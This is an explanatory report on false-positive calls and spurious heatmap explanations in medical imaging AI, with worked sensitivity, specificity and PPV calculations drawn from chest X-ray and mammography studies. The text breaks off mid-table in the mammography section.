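# False positives and spurious explanations in medical imaging AI: healthy versus diseased scans

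## What counts as a false positive on a healthy scan

Medical imaging AI is software that checks X-rays, mammograms and other scans for signs of disease. Hospitals use it to point radiologists to suspicious areas, or to move urgent scans to the front of the reading queue. Like any diagnostic test, it can miss a disease or report one in somebody who does not have it.

A chest X-ray from Sheffield, England, gives a simple example of software reporting disease in a healthy person. A commercial product that searches for lung nodules (small round spots that can be early cancer) circled the end of the patient's left first rib and reported a suspicious nodule. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* (Maiter, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) prints the image beside others in which the software circled a nipple shadow, a pacemaker, an old rib fracture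 or a breast implant. Maiter and colleagues note that radiologists readily dismiss the end of a first rib. But a hospital that sent every such patient for a CT scan would expose healthy people to needless radiation and worry.

The software gave a yes-or-no call and a location as the reason for that call. Either can be wrong while the other is right, so they need separate checks.

A normal scan is an image of a person who does not have the disease in question, though it may show old fractures, scars or implants. A false positive is a normal scan that the model marks as positive. Which scans count as false positives depends on how researchers determine who is ill. Maiter and colleagues went by whether a team of specialists had diagnosed lung cancer, so for them a circle on a harmless scar from an old infection is a false positive. Hwang, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical outcomes and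 actual consequence of lung nodules incidentally detected*, counted a detection as correct if the nodule was real. The same scar is a true positive in their study, where such scars made up 36 of the 51 correct detections. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, checked each X-ray against a CT scan but did not count nodules under 6 mm, which X-rays often fail to show. Their main analysis therefore treats a person with a single 4 mm nodule as nodule-free. These differences make false-positive rates hard to compare across studies.

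### From image to score to call

A classifier is a model that sorts images into classes. Most medical classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable constants (weights). During training, a computer uses labelled images to adjust the weights until those labelled as diseased tend to get high scores and the rest low ones.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network of a common design on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. It turns an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels into a coarse grid of 10 × 10 cells, with 1,024 numbers per cell, each a measure of how strongly some learned pattern appears there. It then averages each of the 1,024 numbers over the whole grid and, for every disease, adds up the averages (a) with learned weights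 (w) and a constant (b):

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second formula maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Because the averaging discards position, a strong response over a rib adds as much to the sum at this last step as the same response over a tumour would.

The software counts a finding as positive when its score is above a set threshold. The product at Hwang and colleagues' hospital scores each abnormality from 0 to 100% and has a threshold of 15%. When a 71-year-old woman with headaches and high blood pressure had a chest X-ray there, the software scored a spot in her right lung field at 17% and labelled it a nodule. CT showed that the spot was a bone island, a harmless dense patch inside a rib.

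A threshold of 20% would have spared her. It would also have removed at least half of that study's 22 false positives, which had a median score of 19.3%. But a quarter of the real nodules scored below 18.9%, so the software would have missed them. A higher threshold also does not remove every false positive. The model in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* mistook normal growth plates in children's hips for fractures, with scores above 0.73.

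A threshold that works well at one hospital can work poorly at another. When Chapagai and colleagues ran their network on X-rays from Stanford with the old thresholds, it detected under 1% of the scans with fluid in the lungs (oedema), down from 42%. Detection fell because the network's scores had shifted while the threshold stayed the same. Given one scan with oedema and one without, the network still scored the one with oedema higher about 83% of the time.

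### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Every call on a scan has one of four outcomes. The counts below come from *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran chest X-ray software on 13,802 routine referrals in Greater Manchester without showing staff the results. Based on earlier studies and audits, they assumed that 1% of the films showed a cancer.

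| | Cancer (138 films) | No cancer (13,664 films) |
|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 125 true positives (TP) | 1,365 false positives (FP) |
| Software negative | 13 false negatives (FN) | 12,299 true negatives (TN) |

Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the standard definitions:

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of diseased scans that the model calls positive.

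Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of normal scans that the model calls negative.

Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's positive calls that are correct.

Sensitivity is calculated only from the cancer column, and specificity only from the no-cancer column. In Manchester the two figures came from different patients. Bramley and colleagues measured sensitivity on a separate group of 1,282 people with confirmed lung cancer, of whom the software flagged 1,164, or 90.8%. (The 125 in the table is 90.8% of the expected 138.) They included only cancers where a radiologist had noticed something on the film, so the figure does not cover tumours too faint to see. Specificity, 90.0%, came from the routine referrals. It could not have been measured on the group of 1,282, because everyone in that group had cancer and a false positive can only occur in someone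 who doesn't.

Specificity can't be calculated from sensitivity. A program that called every scan positive would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Real tests can come close to that. Monaghan and colleagues work through the example of a prostate cancer measure that detects 98% of cancers but clears only 16% of men without cancer. In chest screening, *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three AI products with the doctors who normally read the films first. All three had higher detection rates than the doctors, but they also produced between 0.065 and 0.147 false positives per examination, against 0.002 for the doctors.

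Sensitivity and specificity do move against each other when somebody shifts the threshold of a given model. If S is the score and t the threshold, then

sensitivity = P(S > t, given disease)

specificity = P(S ≤ t, given no disease)

and a lower t raises sensitivity at the expense of specificity. How much specificity it costs depends on how the model scores normal scans, which only normal scans can reveal. Bramley and colleagues changed the list of findings that trigger an alert, which has the same effect as a change of threshold. With 41 findings on the list in place of 18, sensitivity rose from 90.8% to 97.3%. Specificity fell from 90.0% to 62.7%, and the false positives went from 1,365 to 5,100.

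PPV mixes the two columns, and so it depends on prevalence, the share of scans in a given group that show the disease. Among N scans, N × prevalence are diseased, and the model flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other N × (1 − prevalence) are normal, and it flags a share equal to 1 − specificity. Hence, with the obvious abbreviations,

PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

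At the Manchester sensitivity of 90.8% and specificity of 90.0%, a prevalence of 1% gives a PPV of 8.4%, so about eleven of every twelve alerts are false. With the same software and settings, PPV rises to about 50% in a group where 10% have cancer, and to about 90% where half do. Developers often test on enriched datasets, which have a much larger share of diseased scans than a clinic sees, so the PPV they measure can be much higher than a clinic would get. Basar and colleagues drew their cases from patients who had needed a CT scan, a fifth of whom had fluid around the lungs, and they warn that their predictive values are specific to that group.

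A high share of correct negative calls can also mislead when few scans show the disease. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviews an emergency department sample in which 99.7% of the software's negative calls for a collapsed lung were correct. Only 4 of the 346 films showed a collapsed lung, and the software missed one of them. A program that called every film negative would have been correct 98.8% of the time.

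Some studies divide errors by all examinations, which makes misses look rare. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) did this in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography software. In one large Norwegian study it covers, the software missed 212 cancers, which is 0.17% of the examinations but 22% of the cancers.

### What the software marks on a normal scan

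Specificity does not distinguish between false positives with different causes. These causes fall roughly into four kinds: normal anatomy, real but harmless findings, spurious features, and causes that no one can identify.

The rib end is normal anatomy. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) also lists shadows from the breast and shoulder blade, and blood vessels that run straight towards the viewer and so appear as dots. An X-ray flattens the chest into one plane, so many ordinary structures look round and dense from the front.

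A bone island or an old fracture is a real finding that does the patient no harm. False marks on harmless findings are common in breast screening. Of the 304 false marks in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 138 lay on calcium deposits and only 23 on normal breast tissue. Some harmless findings also mislead people. The human second reader overruled the software on 63% of the large benign calcifications but on only 21% of the benign masses. A false alarm over a benign mass is more forgivable than one over a rib, though both lower specificity equally.

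A spurious feature is something in the image that correlates with the disease label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has nothing to do with the patient's age, but if it appears on all the films from one age group, a network can use it to predict age. The best-known case is the chest drain. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains that doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, and that popular datasets contain many X-rays taken after the treatment. Training favors any feature that raises the score on films with the label, and a drain is easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung.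 A model that relies on such a feature has learned a shortcut. It may then report a collapsed lung in a patient who has a drain for some other reason.

The software mistakes the rib end for a nodule because the two look alike. The rib end is not a spurious feature in this sense, since everybody has first ribs and their presence therefore cannot correlate with the label. The pacemaker is harder to classify. The software may have marked it because it is dense and compact, or because pacemakers were more common among the cancer patients in the training data. The circle looks the same in both cases.

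The remaining false positives have no identified cause. Hwang and colleagues found no lesion to account for 2 of their 22 false positives. In *Automated detection of lung nodules and coronary artery calcium using artificial intelligence*, a study of CT scans, a panel of radiologists could not categorise 9 of 56. Some of these marks may rest on spurious features that nobody has recognised, since networks can exploit cues that are not obvious to humans, according to research reviewed in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025).

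The scheme does not fit every case cleanly. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues show a film of a healthy control patient on which the software flagged suspected fluid and two other abnormalities at the base of the lungs. The radiologist judged the film underexposed. This could arguably count as normal anatomy, but the fault lay with the exposure.

### Wrong calls and spurious explanations

A call is wrong when it disagrees with the patient's true condition, and an explanation is spurious when it presents something irrelevant to the disease as evidence for the model's output. The explanation may be a circle, a sentence or, very often, a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Researchers also call a heatmap a saliency map or a feature attribution. Grad-CAM, a common method, computes the heatmap from the same grid of pattern responses that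 produces the score.

A correct call can come with a spurious explanation. If a patient with a collapsed lung already has a drain in place, a network that relies on the drain calls the film positive. The heatmap highlights the drain, yet the result counts as a success towards sensitivity. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) found in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* that their networks recognised collapsed lungs better on films with a drain than on films without. Patients without a drain include those not yet treated, who have the most to gain from detection.

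Lung cancer models may have a similar problem. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports three models whose diagnoses agreed at a rate above 0.99 while their explanations overlapped by less than 0.26. It concludes that the models reached the same answers from different visual evidence. Some of the mismatch may come from LIME, the study's explanation method, which hides patches of an image and records how the score changes. Chapagai and colleagues found that LIME agreed only weakly with two other methods on a single network.

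A wrong call can also come with an explanation that looks sensible. For example, a model may mark a benign breast mass that a careful radiologist would examine too. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps for false positives were usually as well centred on the chest as those for correct calls. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* reports the opposite pattern, with errors tied to areas outside the lungs. The result from Chapagai and colleagues has the broader base, with two networks, three explanation methods and X-rays from three sites. It suggests that a heatmap in a plausible place is little reason to trust a positive call.

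An explanation can also misrepresent the model. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks that demonstrably ignored a hospital tag, yet some heatmaps still made the tag look important. A heatmap that highlights a tag may therefore be wrong, and retraining would help only if the model really does use the tag.

Researchers disagree on how to count a scan when the software reports the right disease but marks the wrong place. Maiter and colleagues count a cancer film with a misplaced circle as a miss. Basar and colleagues count a box in an unrelated location as a false positive, even if it is labeled with the right disease. Zeng and colleagues use a separate category, the location error, and found only one study that reported any.

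When a model correctly answers "no tumour" on a normal scan, there is no lesion for an explanation to highlight. Heatmaps still show colour because the usual processing stretches each map to the full colour range, as *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) describes.

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a smallest set of pixels that meets two conditions. Holding those pixels fixed must make the classifier's answer very likely whatever the rest of the image looks like, and changing them, perhaps along with others, must be able to change the answer. This definition works well enough for "tumour" but not for "no tumour". Because tumours are rare, the answer is almost always "no tumour" anyway, so a single arbitrary, uninformative pixel can qualify as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern propose calculating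 the probabilities over patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring near certainty. The explanation must then cover all the likely tumour sites.

Existing tools are hard to apply to healthy scans because they start by ranking pixels by importance. A brain tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so on a healthy scan every pixel matters equally and there is nothing to rank. Radiologists explain a healthy scan by pointing to the most suspicious region and saying why it is not a tumour. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses a counterfactual image, a copy of the scan edited just enough to change the model's answer from "no tumour" to "tumour". Its example is a scan with a real tumour that the model had missed. On a healthy brain, the edit would have to add something the model identifies as a tumour, and a radiologist could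 then judge whether it looks like one.

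## Chest X-ray software on routine patients

The Samsung nodule software that circled a rib end in Sheffield had European, British and American clearance, and its developers had tested it on X-rays from three countries. But nobody had tested it on patients whom family doctors send for routine chest X-rays, almost none of whom have lung cancer. Maiter and colleagues did this with 5,722 consecutive X-rays from July 2020 to February 2021, without excluding any.

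The software analysed each film on the X-ray machine and sent its result to a research archive, where it could not affect anyone's care. Radiologists reported the films as usual. The researchers then looked up which patients the hospital's lung cancer team had diagnosed, up to six months after the last film, and found 92, or 1.6%.

| | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (of 92) | 56 | 61 |
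| Sensitivity | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| False positives (of 5,630 films without cancer) | 943 | 110 |
| Specificity | 83.3% | 98.0% |
| PPV | 5.6% | 35.7% |

If every flagged patient had had a CT scan, the software's flags would have led to 999 scans and the radiologists' flags to 171, but the software's scans would have found fewer cancers than the radiologists' would have.

The radiologists were a demanding benchmark. Seven chest specialists wrote 91% of the reports, and more than half of the reports mention earlier images, which the software does not use. The comparison also favours the radiologists because a suspicious report leads to tests that help get a cancer diagnosed and counted, whereas nobody acted on the software's marks. A cancer that only the software marked would therefore count as a false positive unless it was found another way. There are unlikely to be many of these among the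 943, because the share of patients with cancer was about what the researchers expected in such a group. Using the radiologists' reports instead of the cancer diagnoses as the standard of truth also made little difference, with specificity at 83.2% and PPV at 5.5%.

Two of the printed films show why the researchers checked the location of each mark. In one, the software circled the left first rib and missed a cancer in the lower part of the left lung. In the other, it circled a pacemaker and missed a tumour at the root of the left lung. If the researchers had recorded only whether the software marked each film, they would have counted both cancers as detected.

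### The effect of patient mix

The developers had trained the software on 17,210 films from one South Korean hospital, 20.3% of which showed a cancerous nodule. They tested it on 800 films from elsewhere, 75% of which showed one. Enriching a dataset this way is practical because, at Sheffield's rate, a developer would need more than 37,000 consecutive films to collect 600 cancers.

In those tests, the software found between 51.1% and 79.1% of the cancers, depending on the dataset, and made between 0.10 and 0.30 false marks per film. In Sheffield, it found 60.9% of the cancers and made 0.18 false marks per film. It performed about as well in the clinic as it had in the tests, but the PPV was only 5.6%.

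The formula for PPV explains how both can be true. With Sheffield's sensitivity and specificity, but with cancer on 75% of the films,

PPV = (0.609 × 0.75) / (0.609 × 0.75 + 0.167 × 0.25) ≈ 0.92

The table below repeats the calculation for all three groups and shows how many films would be classified differently if sensitivity or specificity changed by one percentage point.

| | Films with cancer | Films without | PPV | One point of sensitivity | One point of specificity |
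|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | 600 | 200 | 92% | 6 films | 2 films |
| Training set | about 3,490 | about 13,720 | 48% | 35 films | 137 films |
| Sheffield | 92 | 5,630 | 5.6% | 1 film | 56 films |

In the test sets, a one-percentage-point change in sensitivity affects three times as many films as the same change in specificity, but in Sheffield the change in specificity affects about sixty times as many. A developer who looks only at the test sets therefore has little reason to worry about specificity.

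Almost all of the gap in PPV between the software and the radiologists in Sheffield comes from the films without cancer. If the software had found all 92 cancers and raised the same number of false alarms, its PPV would have been 8.9%. If it had kept its own sensitivity but matched the radiologists' specificity, its PPV would have been about 34%, close to the radiologists' 35.7%.

The test sets also contained too few normal films to measure specificity precisely. With 200 normal films, an estimate near 83% has a margin of error of about five points. In Sheffield, a five-point difference in specificity amounts to nearly 300 false positives.

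These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group of patients, which is only roughly true. Basar and colleagues used one product at one threshold in four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. The share of patients with a visible nodule or mass ranged from 4.0% to 18.8%, and the PPV for that finding from 13% to 69%. If the product had kept its overall sensitivity (77%) and specificity (89%) at every hospital, the difference in prevalence alone would have produced PPVs from about 23% to 62%. The rest of the spread reflects real differences in performance, since specificity varied between 83% and 94%. The hospitals differed in their patients, X-ray machines and use of CT, and the researchers could not tell which of these differences mattered.

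Low PPVs also occur outside Sheffield and for findings other than cancer. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) review a study of 1.3 million chest X-rays from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, where about 1.5% of the films were abnormal. According to their reconstructed counts, the software correctly flagged 18,883 abnormal films and wrongly flagged 354,308 normal ones, giving a PPV of 5% at a specificity of 72.5%.

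### What the software mistook for cancer

Maiter and colleagues reviewed all 943 false positives. Normal anatomy contributed to 69.9% of them, disease other than cancer to 31.2%, and technical factors to 4.8%; a film could have more than one cause. Radiologists had called only 7.8% of these films suspicious for cancer.

The researchers suspect the training data is to blame, mainly because its range of normal images was too narrow. The developers did not report clearly what they counted as normal, so it is unknown whether their normal films included unusual anatomy, signs of age, rotated chests or shadows from clothing, all of which are common in a clinic. The datasets also left out diseases other than cancer. Smoking and industrial dust raise the risk of lung cancer, but they also cause harmless or unrelated changes such as emphysema and pleural plaques (thickened patches on the lining of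 the lung). A network trained only on healthy lungs and cancerous nodules cannot learn that a dense patch may be something else.

A lack of training examples explains why the software would mark a pleural plaque better than why it would mark a rib end. Nearly every normal film in the training set must have shown the first ribs, so a lack of examples can't be the whole reason for marking them. It could still be part of the reason if rib ends in the Sheffield patients, whose median age was 59, looked different from those in the training films.

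Enrichment may have contributed too. A network trained on a set where one film in five shows cancer learns to predict cancer about that often. If a kind of shadow is cancer half the time in the training set, and Sheffield differs only in prevalence, the same shadow is cancer there about 6% of the time. A score that reflects the training set then overstates the risk about eightfold.

A higher threshold would correct for this, but it could not have made the software match the radiologists, because the software's sensitivity was already lower than theirs.

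Maiter and colleagues also point to differences between populations. The software was trained on X-rays from South Korean patients, whereas 79% of the Sheffield patients were white. Other researchers have shown that networks can infer a patient's race from an X-ray, which suggests that normal chests differ between races in ways a network can detect. Nobody in Sheffield retrained the software, so these suspected causes all remain unconfirmed.

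A larger training set does not necessarily prevent such errors. Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Spectrum*, ran software from the company Infervision on films of 1,506 hospital patients in Greifswald, Germany. Its developers had trained it on more than 20,000 annotated images for each type of abnormality. It still reported 3.0 times as many nodules and 2.8 times as many fractures as the radiologists, who had seen its output before they settled any disagreement. It wrongly marked the joint surfaces of the shoulder as fracture lines, dense breast tissue as pneumonia, and the needles of implanted ports as nodules. But it reported only 0.6 times as many cases of fluid around the lungs as the radiologists did, partly because small amounts are easiest to see from the side and the software analyzes only the frontal view.

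### Sorting out normal films

Another use for chest X-ray software is to pick out normal films, so that radiologists can read them later or not at all. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimated UK backlog of 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report.

The consequences of the two errors are different in this use. A false alarm from nodule software may lead to an unnecessary CT scan, while one from sorting software sends the film to a radiologist who would have read it anyway. But if sorting software wrongly labels a film normal, perhaps nobody else will look at it. Developers therefore set the threshold low, so that the software flags nearly every abnormal film, and accept that it will flag many normal ones too.

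A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how much the false-positive rate rises as the threshold is lowered. It plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is highest and the software flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve rises towards the top right, where the software flags everything. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal film scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

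Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, evaluated qXR on 522 films from Frimley Health, an NHS trust, that family doctors and outpatient clinics had requested. Two radiologists judged 458 of the films normal. The area under the curve was 0.92. At the maker's threshold of 0.5, the software flagged 62 of the 64 abnormal films and correctly classed 346 of the 458 normal ones as normal, a specificity of 75.6%. At a threshold of 0.15, it would have flagged all 64 abnormal films but classed only 238 of the normal ones as normal.

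At the lower threshold, the software therefore catches two more abnormal films and sends 108 more normal films to a radiologist. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the two abnormal films mattered. One showed a faint shadow that turned out to be cancer, while the other patient had a normal CT scan afterwards.

A sensitivity of 100% on 64 films is still compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5%, by a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases). Five of the seven researchers worked for the product's maker, Qure.ai.

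Kumar and colleagues compare their result with a Danish study that traded much more specificity for sensitivity. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink, which reports normal films without a radiologist. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal films (99.1% sensitivity) but recognised 120 of 429 normal films as normal (28.0% specificity). The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, according to HealthDay's *AI Has High Sensitivity for Abnormal Chest Radiographs*.

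Patient mix also limits the benefit here. Most of the Danish patients had abnormal films, so the 120 normal films that ChestLink recognised were only 7.8% of the total. RSNA (2023), which publishes the journal, reports 11.6% for outpatients, whose films are more often normal.

The Frimley and Danish results do not lie on one ROC curve, because the products, patients and definitions of normal all differed. Two other studies, like the Frimley one, tried several thresholds on the same films. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, ran Lunit software on 1,670 films from two Dutch hospitals. A second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), used films from four hospitals. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives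 that study's results at three thresholds.

| Films and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Frimley, maker's threshold | 96.9% | 75.6% |
| Frimley, lower threshold | 100% | 52.0% |
| Netherlands, maker's threshold | 74% | 92% |
| Netherlands, lower threshold | 95% | 53% |
| Denmark 2024, highest threshold | 98% | 52.7% |
| Denmark 2024, middle threshold | 99% | 47.1% |
| Denmark 2024, lowest threshold | 99.9% | 24.5% |

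Specificity falls most steeply as sensitivity approaches 100%. In the second Danish study, raising sensitivity from 98% to 99% lowered specificity by less than six percentage points, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% lowered specificity by more than 22. The hardest abnormal films to detect score about as low as many normal films, so no threshold can separate them.

There is a case for accepting that trade-off. When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, it made critical misses at a rate of 2.2%, against 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray*. Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists taking the patient's situation into account, which the software does not do. Sensitivity counts every missed film equally, so the software could match the radiologists' sensitivity and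 still be less safe.

Sorting is also harder when the software looks for many diseases at once, because a false alarm for any one of them is enough to keep a healthy film from counting as normal. Lunit's product was not built to recognise normal films. It scores each of ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. Schalekamp and colleagues subtracted the highest of these scores from 100 to get a score for normality, so a film counts as normal only if all ten scores are low.

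*Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (Giuliani, Masci and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for another version of the same product that illustrate the effect. On 500 films from Rome, the software's specificity for single findings ranged from 82.8% for nodules to 99.9% for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs). If false alarms for the nine findings occurred independently, the chance of a film having none would be the product of the nine specificities, about 63%. The paper reports a specificity of 63.9% for all findings together.

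### Who decides that a film is normal

In Sheffield, the software reported an old, healed rib fracture as a suspicious nodule, which was clearly an error. When software only labels such a film abnormal, whether it has made an error depends on whether the definition of "normal" includes healed fractures.

Kumar and colleagues called a film normal if the patient needed no further imaging or follow-up. By that definition a flag on an old fracture is a false positive, and they think such flags help to explain the modest specificity they measured. The first Danish study, as quoted by Nash and colleagues, called a film normal only if it showed no chronic changes or unusual anatomy, so the same flag would be correct. Schalekamp and colleagues used five categories, from normal to critical, and classed old rib fractures as clinically relevant, along with an enlarged heart.

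Software can mislead even when it correctly reports a fracture. López Alcolea, Fernández Alfonso and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, tested a product in a Madrid emergency department and found that it could not tell old fractures from fresh ones. A doctor checking whether a recent fall broke a rib would count an old fracture as a false alarm.

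In the Dutch data, the software's specificity depends heavily on which films count as normal. The three radiologists classed 479 films as normal and another 332 as having only clinically irrelevant findings, such as a medical device or calcium in the aorta. If only the 479 count as normal, specificity at the maker's threshold is 92%. If the 332 count as normal too, it drops to 79%, because the software flagged 130 of them. At the lower threshold, the same change lowers specificity from 53% to 37% and raises sensitivity from 95% to 98%.

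Some studies do not use the word "normal". *Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* used the category "no actionable disease", which applied to 70.7% of its 14,057 outpatient films. The software identified 29.1% of those. The abstract reports this figure as sensitivity because the software's task was to identify normal films. In this report's terms it is specificity, so readers comparing such studies need to check how each one defines the two terms.

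Experts disagree about how to apply a definition. At the lower threshold, the Dutch software missed four films that the radiologists had classed as urgent, but for three of those films, only two of the three radiologists had chosen that label. One of those three films showed a small lymph node that earlier CT scans had shown to be harmless and stable, so the software's answer was arguably right.

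Follow-up is another way to establish that a film is normal. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, a Japanese study, counted a film as normal if the person stayed free of lung cancer and other chest disease for at least two years. This makes the false-positive rates of the three products fairly reliable. The doctors' much lower rate is less reliable because the researchers chose the films from those the screening doctors had already judged normal, which excluded any film on which the doctors' final verdict was a false alarm.

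For now, software makers and the researchers who test their products each decide what counts as normal. Nash and colleagues, who include two of the Sheffield researchers, want professional bodies or regulators to set the boundaries before hospitals use such software without human review, and want makers to disclose the definition they used in development. The question is partly hypothetical in the UK, where the law still requires a human to sign off each report. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

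### How products perform in 2026

Vasilev and colleagues conclude from 11 studies that software is ready to sort chest X-rays in clinical practice. Their pooled specificity is 94.8%, which would be far better than the Frimley or Danish results. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 53.0% to 99.7%, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular product's specificity. The pooled figure also includes the reviewers' own study, in which they reported no false positives among 315,201 normal films. A Korean study of a similar general population, also in the review, had a specificity of 47.9%. The case for readiness looks weak on specificity.

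*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, September 2026) compared two commercial products from unnamed vendors on 1,707 chest X-rays from a hospital in Ankara, checking the results against CT. For nodules, vendor A's product had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 87%, and vendor B's had 50% and 92%. About half of each product's positive nodule results were correct.

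The PPV of about half depends on the patients, all of whom had needed a CT scan. About 15% of the films in the nodule analysis showed a visible nodule. In Sheffield, radiologists reported a suspicious nodule on about 1.8% of films. At that prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 9% for vendor A and 10% for vendor B. These estimates may be somewhat low, since people who need a CT scan probably have more scars and other harmless findings that cause false alarms. Still, they suggest that most of the software's nodule alerts would be wrong on ordinary referrals.

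Vendor B's results for collapsed lungs were much worse. It reported 400, of which 17 were real and 383 were false alarms, a PPV of 4%. Vendor A reported 32, of which 12 were real. The difference in false alarms is clear, but the difference in sensitivity is uncertain because only 20 films in the analysis showed a collapsed lung. For fractures, vendor B raised only 7 false alarms but missed 91 of 127. A single product can therefore flag one finding far too readily and another too rarely. Vendor B had trained its product on about 4 million films, more than ten times as many as vendor A reports using.

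False alarms also add up across findings. The product that Basar and colleagues tested checks for seven abnormalities. It produced 487 false-positive findings on 940 films, or about 52 per 100 films, and some films had several.

A radiologist who checks the software's output will not necessarily remove its false positives. In the Rome study, Giuliani and colleagues had two radiologists with less than a year's experience read the 500 X-rays alone and then, three months later, with the software. Their sensitivity rose from just over 80% to about 99%, but their specificity fell from 93.2% to 87.8% for one and from 95.5% to 89.5% for the other. The researchers found that the two radiologists had accepted some of the software's false alarms without critical review. The gain in sensitivity may be inflated, because the senior radiologist who set the reference standard had also used the software.

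A hospital that wants fewer false alarms may not be able to try a different threshold. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues could not adjust the thresholds of both products or see all their scores. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2026, describes the same difficulty with a product already in routine use. The product gives each finding a score from 1 to 100 and calls anything above 50 positive, but the researchers could not see scores of 50 or below. Without those scores, they could not draw a ROC curve for their own patients or work out the trade-offs of another threshold.

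## Mammography software on women without cancer

Breast screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms, and fewer than one in a hundred of them turns out to have cancer. Nearly every mammogram (breast X-ray) that screening software analyses is therefore normal. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, tested a product on normal scans alone. They took negative screening exams from Duke University Medical Center in North Carolina and kept only women who had no diagnosis of breast cancer, or of atypia (abnormal cells that can precede it), in the next two years. From these women they drew a random sample of 4,855, chosen so that white, Black, Asian and Hispanic women each made up between 19% and 28%. The exams were tomosynthesis scans, in which a computer combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast.

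Because nobody in the sample had cancer, every positive call was a false positive. This also makes groups easier to compare. In an ordinary screening sample, good software should flag a larger share of women aged 75 than aged 45, because cancer is more common at 75. Among women without cancer, a higher share of positive calls means lower specificity. But such a study can't measure sensitivity. If the software flags more healthy women in one group, it may also find more of that group's cancers, as it would with a lower threshold.

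The software was iCAD's ProFound AI 3.0, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software*. It gives each exam two scores. The case score, from 0 to 100, measures how likely the exam is to show a cancer now, and the risk score estimates the chance of a cancer in the coming year. Nguyen and colleagues used the maker's threshold for each. According to AJMC's *Patient Characteristics Affect AI Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2024), a case score above 49 counted as suspicious, and the software flagged about 17% of the exams. Its specificity was therefore about 83%, similar to that of the chest software in Sheffield.

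To compare groups, the researchers used logistic regression. It models the odds of a false positive, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of one:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b(race) + b(age) + b(density)

Raising e to the power of one of these b terms gives an odds ratio, which is a group's odds divided by the odds of a reference group that is otherwise alike. Density is the share of the breast made up of glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do.

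| Score | Group | Reference group | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Black | White | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) |
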